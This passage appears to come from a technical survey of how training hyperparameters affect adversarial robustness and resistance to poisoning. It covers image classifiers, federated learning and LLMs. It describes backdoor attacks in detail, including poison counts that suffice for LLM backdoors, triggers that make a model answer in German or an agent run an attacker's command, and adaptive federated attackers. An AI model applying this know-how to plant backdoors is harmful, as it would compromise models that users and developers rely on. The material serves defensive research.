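2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and move every colour value by a step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Cut back any change that exceeds $\varepsilon$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically until there have been ten attack steps.
5. Update the weights with one ordinary training step on the altered images.

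The next batch needs a new attack because the weights have changed. Suppose $\varepsilon$ = 8/255 and $\alpha$ = 2/255, which are common values, and a colour value starts three levels above its original. If the gradient points up each time, the change grows to five levels, then seven, then nine, which step 3 cuts back to eight. Ten steps are enough to cross the whole permitted range, from eight levels below the original to eight above.

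Adversarial training adds four settings to those of ordinary training: the perturbation size $\varepsilon$, the number of attack steps, the step size $\alpha$, and the fraction of each batch to attack. TRADES, a popular variant, penalises differences between the model's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of an image. It adds another setting, $\beta$, which weights that penalty against accuracy on clean images.

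Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the attack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measures computation in forward passes, which are single runs of the network on a batch. An ordinary training step takes about three. Ten attack steps take 20 and TRADES needs another seven, so each training step takes nine times as much computation as usual. By the same count, plain adversarial training with three attack steps would take about three times as much computation as ordinary training, which is why researchers often use three steps on ImageNet, as in *Generalist++* (2025).

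### How strong should the training attack be?

A stronger attack during training does not always produce a more robust model. In *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) varied $\varepsilon$ and the share of attacked examples for two classifiers, one for MNIST digits and one for house numbers in SVHN, a set of street photographs. For each dataset, they trained 50 combinations of these settings ten times each, and tested every model with PGD at a fixed limit of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 (about 8/255) for SVHN.

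Robust accuracy rose with both settings up to a point and then fell sharply. The best region differed between the two datasets, and SVHN had several separate peaks. Duesterwald and colleagues concluded that no single setting suits all cases. They attributed the sharp falls to networks too small to fit such difficult examples, and noted that another group had trained a wider network on SVHN with every example attacked and $\varepsilon$ at 0.047. The right attack strength therefore seems to depend on the size of the network as well as the data.

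Clean accuracy fell as the training attack got stronger, so they proposed searching within an accuracy budget. The engineer decides how many points of clean accuracy the system can afford to lose. The search then tries combinations, discards those that lose more, and keeps the most robust of the rest. A grid search over 50 combinations found these:

| Dataset | Budget | Share attacked | Training ε | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
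|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 86% | 0.49 | 97.4% | 93.4% |
| MNIST | 1.6 points | 49% | 0.22 | 98.0% | 92.7% |
| SVHN | None | 48% | 0.049 | 70.9% | 40.0% |
| SVHN | 14 points | 22% | 0.032 | 85.6% | 38.3% |

On SVHN, the budget kept clean accuracy almost 15 points higher than selecting for robust accuracy alone would have, and lowered robust accuracy by less than two points. The method requires dozens of adversarial training runs, which is feasible for networks of this size but takes a lot of compute for large ones.

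Some researchers instead soften the attack by stopping it early on training images and allowing more steps later in training. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. Clean accuracy rose from 82.5% to as much as 86.6%. Robust accuracy fell by less than a point against a ten-step PGD attack, but by about two points or more against AutoAttack, a stronger and now standard set of four attacks.

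### When to stop

In ordinary deep learning, people usually train for as long as they can afford, because accuracy on new data tends to keep improving or at least not get worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training behaves differently. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after epoch 100, when the schedule first cut the learning rate. It then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images continued to improve. They call this robust overfitting, and they found it on four datasets:

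| Dataset | Limit (ε) | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training a published model. The model's robust accuracy varied widely over the last few epochs, so the size of its drop is uncertain.

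A training script that saves the final weights would deliver the less robust model in every row. Its training loss would be lower than at peak robustness, so the problem would not show up in the usual logs. The stopping rule is therefore a security setting. It takes little extra work to hold back some images, attack them during training, and keep the weights that do best on them. With 1,000 held-back CIFAR-10 images, this gave a ResNet-18 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the best weights chosen in hindsight using the test images.

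Rice and colleagues also tried smoother learning-rate schedules, stronger penalties on the weights and two ways of altering the training images. None of these worked better on its own than stopping early. The smoother schedules still led to overfitting, and their best robust accuracy was lower than that of a schedule with a sudden cut in the learning rate.

Early stopping also changed how newer methods compared with plain adversarial training. TRADES had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a substantial advance over plain adversarial training. Rice and colleagues used the same architecture and test attack and got 57.7% from plain adversarial training by stopping early. The TRADES result had also relied on early stopping, and when they trained it to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

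How soon overfitting starts depends on the data. Recent models trained on tens of millions of synthetic images process each image only a few times, and some do well without early stopping. Checking robust accuracy on held-out images works whether or not a model needs early stopping, so it is a safer rule than a fixed number of epochs. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) selects its robust models this way.

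### Weight decay and other inherited settings

Adversarial training also has all the settings of ordinary training, and for years researchers chose them inconsistently. Pang and colleagues compared 21 published methods for CIFAR-10. Nine used a weight decay of 0.0002, eight used 0.0005 and four used 0.0001. Learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.3, and only two methods used early stopping.

To measure the effect, they trained a WideResNet-34-10 (34 layers, ten times the basic width) with plain adversarial training, changing only the weight decay:

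| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ten-step PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.9% | 49.5% | 46.4% |
| 0.0002 | 86.1% | 52.1% | 48.7% |
| 0.0005 | 86.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% |

The abstract's figure of "more than 7%" is for PGD attacks. Against AutoAttack, the difference is 5.8 points. These results use the best weights from each run, so they don't just repeat the finding about early stopping. Pang and colleagues found that models with low weight decay overfit sooner, but a weight decay of 0.0005 still performed better when they cut the learning rate before overfitting began.

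A difference this large can reverse a comparison between methods. With each method's developers' own settings, TRADES reached 51.5% accuracy against AutoAttack and plain adversarial training reached 52.2%. When both methods used the same settings, including a weight decay of 0.0005, TRADES led by 53.8% to 51.9%.

Another inconsistency concerned batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the signals inside a network. While the attack is being generated, the layer can use statistics from the current batch ("train mode") or averages collected over many batches ("eval mode"). Across six architectures, eval mode raised clean accuracy by one to two points and changed accuracy against AutoAttack by at most a third of a point, far less than weight decay does.

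With the learning rate fixed, increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 lowered the WideResNet's robust accuracy against PGD from 56.6% to 50.2%. Raising the learning rate in proportion brought accuracy back to 55.5%, much as Kamath and colleagues had found for ordinary training. Mild label smoothing, which trains the model to be slightly less than fully confident in the right answer, added between 0.5 and 1 percentage points.

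A ResNet-18 trained using stochastic gradient descent with momentum also had higher accuracy under AutoAttack than one trained using Adam (48.5% against 44.0%). However, the Adam runs all started from a learning rate of 0.0001, which may explain part of the gap.

Many researchers now start from similar defaults. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) uses a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0005 and a training schedule taken from Pang and colleagues. Shared defaults make new claims easier to judge, because the gains claimed for new methods are still about as large as the loss from a poorly chosen weight decay. The method in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, adds 4.99 points to the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

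### Architecture

Larger networks usually gain slightly more from adversarial training. When Pang and colleagues doubled the width of their WideResNet, robust accuracy against AutoAttack rose from 52.2% to 53.3%. Rice and colleagues found that wider networks reached higher peak robustness but still lost robustness if trained too long.

The type of network can matter more than its width. Among five smaller architectures with similar numbers of weights, DenseNet-121 reached 51.6% robust accuracy, while the other four scored between 48.5% and 48.7%. DenseNet-121 also had the highest clean accuracy of the five.

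The activation function, which each unit applies to its input, has a smaller effect if the choice is sensible. Replacing ReLU with Softplus, a smooth version of it, gained 0.7 points against PGD on a ResNet-18 and about half a point against AutoAttack on the WideResNet. Replacing ReLU with tanh lost more than four points on the ResNet-18.

Settings that work well for one architecture can fail on another. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues applied adversarial training to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how they relate. Their paper, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, compares optimisers on CIFAR-10. With stochastic gradient descent, the standard choice for WideResNets, their transformer reached only 75% clean accuracy. With a newer optimiser called Lion, it reached 94.4% clean accuracy and 71.3% robust accuracy.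 For a WideResNet, switching to Lion changed robust accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

The best $\beta$ for TRADES was 3 for the transformer, compared with 5 for WideResNets in earlier work. Raising $\beta$ from 2 to 6 lowered the transformer's clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1%, while robust accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of 71%. Copying the WideResNet value would therefore lower the transformer's clean accuracy by a point without improving its robustness.

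*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) reports that small changes to the architecture and training scheme significantly affect robustness on ImageNet. The most notable change was to the stem, the part of a network that first processes the image, where convolutional layers replaced a simple division into patches.

Comparisons between published ImageNet models are hard to interpret because the models differ in training as well as architecture. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examines four leading robust models, all trained with three attack steps at 4/255. The three newer architectures were trained for 300 epochs with AdamW and strong image alterations, while the ResNet-101 was trained on a shorter schedule with stochastic gradient descent. If the ResNet-101 is less robust, the cause may be its training rather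 than its architecture.

### Data and scale

The largest recent gains on CIFAR-10 have come from adding millions of training images generated by diffusion models. Wu and colleagues trained the same transformer with different mixtures of real and generated images. Using 90% generated images instead of only real ones raised robust accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack from 56.9% to 73.8% and clean accuracy from 77.2% to 94.4%, a combined improvement that few settings match.

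Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more data and larger models could go. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated images and fitted a formula for the loss, which combines performance on clean and attacked images. For generated images of perfect quality, it is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. Doubling $N$ shrinks the first term by about 15%, and doubling $D$ does about the same to the second. The two should therefore grow at roughly the same rate as the computing budget increases.

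By this standard, the previous record holder, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million weights, was too large for its compute budget. A WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million weights, trained on more data with the same compute, raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%. The smaller network is deeper and narrower, but its training data also changed, so the result does not isolate the effect of depth.

Ordinary settings had to change as the number of images grew. In a preliminary search, the best learning rate was 0.3 for up to 10 million images, 0.2 for up to 200 million and 0.1 for 300 million. The best batch size rose from 1,024 to 2,048 above 10 million images.

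The constant 0.48 in the formula remains however large the model and dataset become, and it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Reaching that accuracy would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the models the team trained, but part of the ceiling seems to come from the test itself. When three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best model had misclassified, they often chose the wrong class too. The team judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the original object, so even a perfect classifier could not be expected to label those correctly.

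### Current scores and the price in clean accuracy

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack. The model from Madry and colleagues scores 44.0%. The model from Rice and colleagues, which uses the same basic method with early stopping and a wider network, scores 53.4%. The best model from Bartoldson and colleagues scores 73.7%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it in first place.

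Wu and colleagues report a higher score for a large transformer, which was not on the leaderboard as of April 2026. They trained it for 10,000 epochs and the WideResNet they compared it with for 2,000. After 2,000 epochs, the transformer scored 72.2%, so longer training accounts for much of its lead.

| Benchmark | Limit (ε) | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
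| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | ViT-L/2, Wu and colleagues | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16, first on the leaderboard | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | ViT-L/2, Wu and colleagues | 82.5% | 44.1% |

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0% robust and 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet, where the usual perturbation limit is 4/255. The team trained a very large transformer on billions of low-resolution samples, using only two or three attack steps.

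These models still fail on a quarter or more of attacked images, and on more than half for CIFAR-100. They are also less accurate on ordinary images than models without adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. At the limits in the table, the average loss of clean accuracy was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. When only identical architectures are compared, the CIFAR-100 loss falls to 14.0 points and the others hardly change.

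The averages include models from as far back as 2018, and the best recent models lose less clean accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues' model reaches 93.7%, about two points below the 96.0% that Bunzel gives for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10. But about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models had extra training data, which could have made an ordinary model more accurate too. Adversarial training itself may therefore reduce accuracy more than these gaps suggest, and a team can measure the reduction only by training an ordinary model on the same data.

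## Can training settings limit poisoning and backdoors?

Training settings can partly limit poisoning and backdoors. Researchers have found settings that force an attacker to corrupt roughly three to five times as much training data before a backdoor works, though this usually lowers accuracy on clean data by one to three points. In federated learning, where many devices train one model together, good settings can also make a backdoor fade soon after the attacker leaves. But attackers often need very little poisoned data to begin with. One image classifier began to learn a backdoor from three poisoned images out of 50,000, and settings that raised that number about fivefold still let an attacker succeed with 16.

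### A backdoor as a second task

A backdoor is a second task the model learns, in which it gives the attacker's answer whenever a trigger, such as a small patch, appears. The model learns this task and the main one through the same gradient steps, so the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs affect both. The effects may differ in size because far fewer training examples contain the backdoor. Settings that stop a model from fitting small groups of unusual examples should limit the backdoor more than the main task.

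Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, developed a way to find such settings. They assume that the attacker can contribute part of the training data, for example through social media accounts, but cannot change the training process. The resources an attacker needs then grow roughly in proportion to the amount of data to corrupt. They also assume that the engineer does not know which backdoor to expect and does not want to rebuild the training system around a specialised defence.

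### The resistance point

To measure a configuration's resistance, the engineer trains the model several times with a growing share of poisoned data. After each run, the engineer measures backdoor accuracy, which is how often the model gives the attacker's answer on inputs with the trigger. Backdoor accuracy starts low, climbs steeply and then levels off as the poisoned share grows. The resistance point is the share at which the climb begins to slow, where the curve's second derivative changes sign. In practice, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use the share at which backdoor accuracy is halfway between its lowest and highest values.

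Nobody can test every possible backdoor, so one approach uses a single test task that should be easier to learn than any realistic backdoor. The task links a random pattern covering 5% of the input to a fixed label. Larger triggers need fewer poisoned examples, but an attacker who can cover 5–10% of an input has little use for a backdoor, because adversarial patches covering 2–10% of an image can already fool models that nobody has poisoned. A backdoor worth planting would therefore have a smaller or subtler trigger and need more poisoned examples than the test task.

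This is a practical argument rather than a proof. Some patches work without access to the target model, but an attacker who can't make a reliable patch might still want a backdoor with a large trigger. The test task was at least the easiest in the experiments. The strongest realistic backdoor that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried on CIFAR-10 needed nine poisoned images, while the test task needed three.

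### A search with two goals

The method adds a second goal to the search for settings that most engineers already run:

1. Search for settings that give high clean accuracy.
2. Measure the resistance point under those settings.
3. Poison the training data with the test task at twice that share, and search again for settings that combine high clean accuracy with low backdoor accuracy.
4. Measure the resistance point under the new settings.

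If step 3 used too little poison, the model would fail to learn the backdoor under almost any settings, so the search would not show which settings are good. With too much poison, only settings that ruin the main task would keep the backdoor out.

Some search tools can handle only one goal. For these, the engineer can maximise a weighted score, where $A$ is clean accuracy, $A_\star$ is accuracy on the test task and $\alpha$ sets the balance:

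$$\alpha A - (1-\alpha)A_\star$$

An engineer who would give up 3 points of clean accuracy to cut backdoor accuracy from 100% to zero should set $\alpha$ to 100/103, or about 0.97, so that the loss and the gain cancel out.

The two searches trained 459 models per task. For CIFAR-10, at eight to ten minutes each, that is 61 to 77 hours on one graphics processor. The results for the test task were as follows, with the percentages also converted into numbers of examples:

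| Dataset | Training examples | Clean accuracy | Resistance point | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 60,000 | 92.7% → 90.5% | 0.035% → 0.120% | 21 → 72 |
| CelebA (is the person smiling?) | 162,770 | 92.8% → 91.4% | 0.031% → 0.121% | 50 → 197 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 89.3% → 86.5% | 0.006% → 0.032% | 3 → 16 |
| ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 57.9% → 54.6% | 0.004% → 0.010% | 51 → 128 |
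| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 2,490 | 70.2% → 68.9% | 0.402% → 1.566% | 10 → 39 |

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov summarise the gain as three- to fivefold, although the gain on ImageNet was only 2.5-fold. Resistance to four more realistic backdoors on CIFAR-10 rose 2.7- to 3.7-fold. A one-pixel trigger needed 294 poisoned images instead of 97. The strongest of the four, in which every poisoned image keeps its correct label, needed 33 instead of 9, which is still not many for an attacker to slip into a dataset scraped from the web.

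Larger gains substantially reduce clean accuracy. In another run on CIFAR-10, a ninefold gain lowered it from 89.3% to 74.5%, and a hundredfold gain lowered it to 46.9%.

No single setting accounts for the improvement. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov estimated how much of the variation between models each setting explained. The choice of optimiser scored 0.36 for clean accuracy and 0.05 for the backdoor, while momentum scored 0.01 for clean accuracy and 0.07 for the backdoor. An engineer who tuned only the settings that matter for accuracy could therefore overlook some that matter for security.

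### The cost to rare classes

A model that ignores small groups of unusual examples may also ignore rare but genuine examples. To test this, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat pictures from CIFAR-10's training data, leaving 500, and searched for resistant settings. The settings they found lowered accuracy on cats.

Overall accuracy can hide this kind of harm. In a test set with ten equal classes, a 20-point fall on cats alone would lower overall accuracy by only two points. An engineer who adopts resistant settings should check accuracy for each class. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest collecting more balanced data or adding fairness as another goal in the search.

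### Federated learning

In federated learning, the training data stays on the devices where people produced it. Google uses the technique to improve next-word predictions in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple uses it to personalise Siri. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. A central server sends the current model to a selection of devices, called clients.
2. Each client trains the model on its own data for a few passes, called local epochs.
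3. Each client sends back the change in the weights.
4. The server averages the changes, giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the average to the model.

Federated learning gives an attacker more control than ordinary training does. A malicious client can poison its data, choose its own learning rate and enlarge the model update it sends back, while honest clients use the settings the server announces.

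In an early test, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov applied their search to federated training on CIFAR-10. The share of clients that an attacker had to control rose from 4% to 9%, while clean accuracy fell by 2.4 points. However, the attacker in this test could change only the data.

Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, studied attackers who also control their own training. They first compared the experimental settings of 15 backdoor attacks, all from leading conferences and with public code. Malicious clients trained for anywhere from 1 to 15 local epochs. Honest clients nearly always trained for two, but their learning rates ranged from 0.001 to 0.1 even among experiments that kept the rate fixed. Lachnit and Karame call the honest clients' settings ad hoc. If those settings affect how well an attack works, the published results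 are hard to compare.

### Why the honest learning rate matters

With one training step per client, the averaged update is

$$\theta^{t} = \theta^{t-1} - (1-\alpha)\,\eta_b\nabla F_b - \alpha\,\eta_m\nabla F_m$$

Here $\alpha$ is the malicious share of the clients, $\eta_b$ and $\eta_m$ are the learning rates of the honest and malicious clients, and $F_b$ and $F_m$ are the losses they minimize. If the two gradients have equal length and point in opposite directions, the model moves in the attacker's direction when $\alpha\eta_m > (1-\alpha)\eta_b$.

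If 10% of the clients are malicious, the attacker needs a learning rate more than nine times the honest one, which is above 0.45 when the honest rate is 0.05 and above 4.5 when it is 0.5. The formula puts no upper limit on the attacker's rate, but in real training a very high rate makes the weights diverge, which destroys the backdoor along with everything else the model has learned. Raising the honest rate therefore helps because it pushes the rate the attacker needs closer to that practical limit. Lachnit and Karame add that high learning rates tend to help a model generalise, which makes it less likely to memorise a backdoor.

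The experiments covered four recent attacks. A3FL keeps adjusting the trigger to anticipate how the shared model will change. Chameleon makes poisoned images look more like the target class in the model's internal representation. DarkFed uses synthetic data instead of real examples, and FCBA splits the trigger among several clients. In the main experiments, 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, and 10 clients took part in each round. The attack began after 1,000 rounds and lasted 200.

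The table below shows how many percentage points the highest backdoor accuracy fell when the honest clients changed one setting. The highest accuracy is the best that the attacker achieved across a range of values for the same setting.

| Honest clients' setting | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | FCBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, 0.05 → 0.5 | 4.3 | 51.8 | 41.3 | 32.3 |
| Local epochs, 2 → 20 | 13.0 | 62.2 | 35.5 | 27.3 |
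| Batch size, 128 → 32 | 3.9 | 23.7 | 67.3 | – |
| Momentum, 0.8 → 0.99 | 6.3 | 18.4 | 10.3 | 26.8 |
| Weight decay, 0.0001 → 0.001 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 14.5 | 9.9 |

There is no figure for FCBA, which made the shared model collapse at some batch sizes. Like a higher learning rate, more local epochs and smaller batches help because they let honest clients move the model further in each round.

The loss of clean accuracy varies. On CIFAR-10, an honest learning rate of 0.2 gave about the same clean accuracy as 0.05, and smaller batches lowered it by less than a point for three of the attacks. High momentum lowered it by up to 24.8 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 image classes, raising the learning rate to 0.5 lowered clean accuracy by up to 20.8 points and FCBA's backdoor accuracy by 19.5.

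The A3FL attack barely weakened while it was under way, but its backdoor faded faster afterwards. Lachnit and Karame measure how long a backdoor persists by its 50%-lifespan, the number of rounds after the attack for which backdoor accuracy stays above 50%. Raising the honest clients' learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 cut A3FL's longest lifespan by 87%. Weight decay had almost no effect during the attack but cut the longest lifespan by 96%.

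### How a learning-rate drop made A3FL look stronger

In the original A3FL experiments, the honest clients' learning rate dropped suddenly to 0.002 just as the attack began. With such small steps, honest clients could do little to counter the backdoor during the attack or erase it afterwards. Lachnit and Karame repeated the experiment but kept the honest clients' learning rate at 0.02. Backdoor accuracy after the attack fell by about 42% and the backdoor's lifespan by up to 79%, although clean accuracy also fell by up to 9.7%.

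Low learning rates are normal late in training, and federated averaging needs a falling rate to converge, but the drop makes comparisons with other attacks misleading. The FCBA and DarkFed experiments, for example, used a learning rate of 0.1 for honest clients, which is fifty times higher. A patient attacker could also take advantage of the drop by waiting until the honest clients' rate is low before joining.

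### An attacker who adapts

The server announces the honest settings to every client, so malicious clients know them too. Lachnit and Karame tested two attackers that exploit this. The greedy attacker picks the best response to each honest setting separately. The stronger attacker searches over all the malicious settings together, with the NSGA-II algorithm that Zimmer and Karame used to tune image classifiers.

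Defenders have less freedom than attackers because they must commit to one configuration before they know which attack they will face, and all honest clients need to use it. When Lachnit and Karame let each client pick its settings at random, four of six training runs failed to converge.

After comparing 24 configurations, the paper recommends a learning rate of 0.15 that shrinks by 0.1% each round, momentum of 0.9, weight decay of 0.0005, batches of 32 and ten local epochs. With these settings and no other defence, the lifespan of the A3FL backdoor fell from 1,000 rounds to at most 14, the 98.6% reduction reported in the abstract. The original backdoor may have lasted longer, because observation stopped at 1,000 rounds. Clean accuracy fell by 2.9 points during the attack, but afterwards it was about 87%, the same as with the original settings.

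During the attack, however, the backdoor still worked most of the time. Backdoor accuracy fell from 95.6% to about 75% when the adaptive attacker tried to keep clean accuracy within five points of normal, and only to about 85% when the attacker ignored clean accuracy. The recommended settings therefore make this backdoor temporary but do not prevent it. In a service that never stops training, an attacker who keeps control of some clients could keep renewing it.

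Across the four attacks, backdoor accuracy fell by an average of 31.3 points against the stronger attacker, or about 25 points if FCBA is excluded. Under FCBA, the model barely worked. Its clean accuracy during the attack was only 12%, little better than guessing among ten classes, compared with 63% under the original settings. That result would suit an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the service. Backdoor accuracy under FCBA was 3%, which is worse than guessing, so the search on the attacker's behalf may have missed better options.

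Settings also interact with other defences. The recommended settings worked well with FoolsGold, which reduces the influence of clients that send suspiciously similar updates. A3FL's backdoor accuracy after the attack fell from 65% to 20%, with no loss of clean accuracy. They worked badly with Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. Clean accuracy under A3FL fell from 74% to 55%, and backdoor accuracy during the attack rose from 16% to 57%. Some of that rise may come from the attacker rather than the settings, because the attacker did not adapt in the original runs.

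Lachnit and Karame's settings reduce communication between server and clients, but they use more of each phone's processor time and battery. The model reaches 80% accuracy in 164 rounds instead of 247, but each selected client makes ten passes through its data per round instead of two. That adds up to 1,640 passes instead of 494, more than three times as many. This contradicts Lachnit and Karame's claim that the settings add no computation overall because training takes fewer rounds.

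### When everyone shares the same settings

Following this advice in ordinary, centralised training could make poisoning easier. The same learning rate applies to clean and poisoned examples there, so raising it also makes each update from the poisoned ones larger.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 examples, with a backdoor that made the model answer in German after a trigger phrase. At the highest learning rate, 20 poisoned examples were enough for the backdoor to work more than 80% of the time. At a learning rate 16 times lower, it took 90. This 4.5-fold gain in resistance is about as large as the gains from the two-goal search. Low learning rates also hindered transfer attacks on image classifiers, but in federated learning, a high learning rate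 for honest clients helps.

The effect of batch size reverses in the same way. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) examines models that write short descriptions of code. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the average success rate of the backdoors fell from over 80% with a batch size of 1 to under 5% with a batch size of 32. A poisoned example gets its own training step when the batch size is 1, while a larger batch dilutes it with clean examples and reduces the total number of steps. In federated learning, by contrast, when honest participants use small batches, only they gain extra steps.

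The large batches may also have hurt the main task. At a batch size of 32, the PLBART model scored only 2.7 on a measure of how closely its summaries matched human-written ones, while two other models stayed above 17. Backdoor success may have fallen partly because some models learned less overall.

### Percentage or count?

The resistance point is a percentage, which suits attacks that must corrupt a fixed share of the data. For language models, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters instead. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. Their backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install the backdoor, but 100 were not.

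Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a share about 22 times smaller, but the backdoor worked equally well. This is probably because clean documents don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to undo what the model learns from the poisoned ones.

If an attack needs $n$ poisoned examples and the dataset has $N$ examples, the resistance point is $n/N$. It shrinks as the dataset grows, even if $n$ stays the same. A resistance point measured in a small trial run is therefore too high for a much larger dataset. For example, the 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens (short pieces of text). If a developer limited each contributor to 0.01% of that text, one contributor could still supply 26 million tokens. At the average length in the experiment, that is about 15,000 poisoned documents, or about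 60 times as many as the attacker needs.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's search compares two configurations on the same dataset, so its gains are the same whether poisoned examples are measured as a percentage or a count. A fivefold gain in one is a fivefold gain in the other. Only the absolute percentages are risky to apply to another dataset.

Their results do not show whether a constant count also holds for image classifiers. Across the five datasets in the table above, the initial resistance points differ by a factor of 100 and the counts by a factor of only 17, which supports a constant count. But ImageNet's resistance point is nearly the same as CIFAR-10's even though it has about 26 times as many training images, which supports a constant percentage. The tasks, models and training times also differ, so a proper test would vary the size of one dataset and keep everything else fixed.

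The constant count also comes from tests of simple backdoors, and in a simulation by Souly and colleagues, a later round of training on good behaviour nearly removed one of them. However, in the more recent *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the initial training text, and the backdoor survived when they used clean data to turn the models into agents. It made an agent run an attacker's command when the agent encountered certain file paths. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded for 13% of prompts in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion.

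All three models trained on the same amount of text, so larger models learned more from the same poison. The largest still occasionally ran the command at a poison rate of 0.0005%. That rate amounts to about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

Sometimes neither the number nor the percentage of poisoned examples is enough. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a backdoor meant to make a language model answer in German when the user's name is Michael. With a training set of 30,000 examples, the model did so 58.7% of the time when 30% of the examples were poisoned, but never when all of them were. Adding clean data to a fixed amount of poison could strengthen the backdoor. The halfway rule for the resistance point fails here because it uses the accuracies at 0% and 100% poison as its endpoints, and both are zero.

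The percentage of poisoned data is still the natural measure when an attacker wants to make a model worse in general. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on text containing different shares of corrupted data and tested them on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, roughly followed $C\varepsilon^a$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share, so clean data does dilute this kind of harm. The values of $C$ and $a$ changed with model size and training length, so a developer cannot take them from a small model and apply them to a large one.

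## Do more trees make a detector safer, or only slower to attack?

In the experiments behind this question, more trees made one kind of detector much slower to attack, but nobody measured whether they also made it harder to fool. Generating 92,270 adversarial examples against a forest of 81 trees took about 31 hours, or about 1.2 seconds each. Studies that measure accuracy under attack find that ensembles of 80 to 200 trees can fail badly. Training the trees to resist attack helps much more than changing their number.

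### The vehicle-network experiments

A car's control units, which run parts such as the engine and brakes, exchange messages over a shared network called the controller area network (CAN) bus. An intrusion detector on this network classifies messages as normal or malicious. An attacker who can alter malicious messages so that the detector classifies them as normal may go unnoticed.

In *Leveraging Trustworthy AI for Automotive Security in Multi-Domain Operations*, Barletta, Caivano and colleagues (2025) asked whether the number of trees in a detector could serve as a defence. They present choosing this number as trustworthy AI by design, because the developer builds in the protection through a setting. Two companion papers cover the same experiment: *Towards the Responsible/Trustworthy AI in Multi-Domain Operations for Cyber Social Security*, by Barletta, Caivano and colleagues, and *Cybersecurity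 Education in Multi-Domain Operations*, by Caivano, Catalano and colleagues.

The team compared three models made of decision trees: a random forest, gradient boosting and XGBoost. Unlike a random forest, gradient boosting trains its trees in rounds, each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. XGBoost is a popular implementation of gradient boosting.

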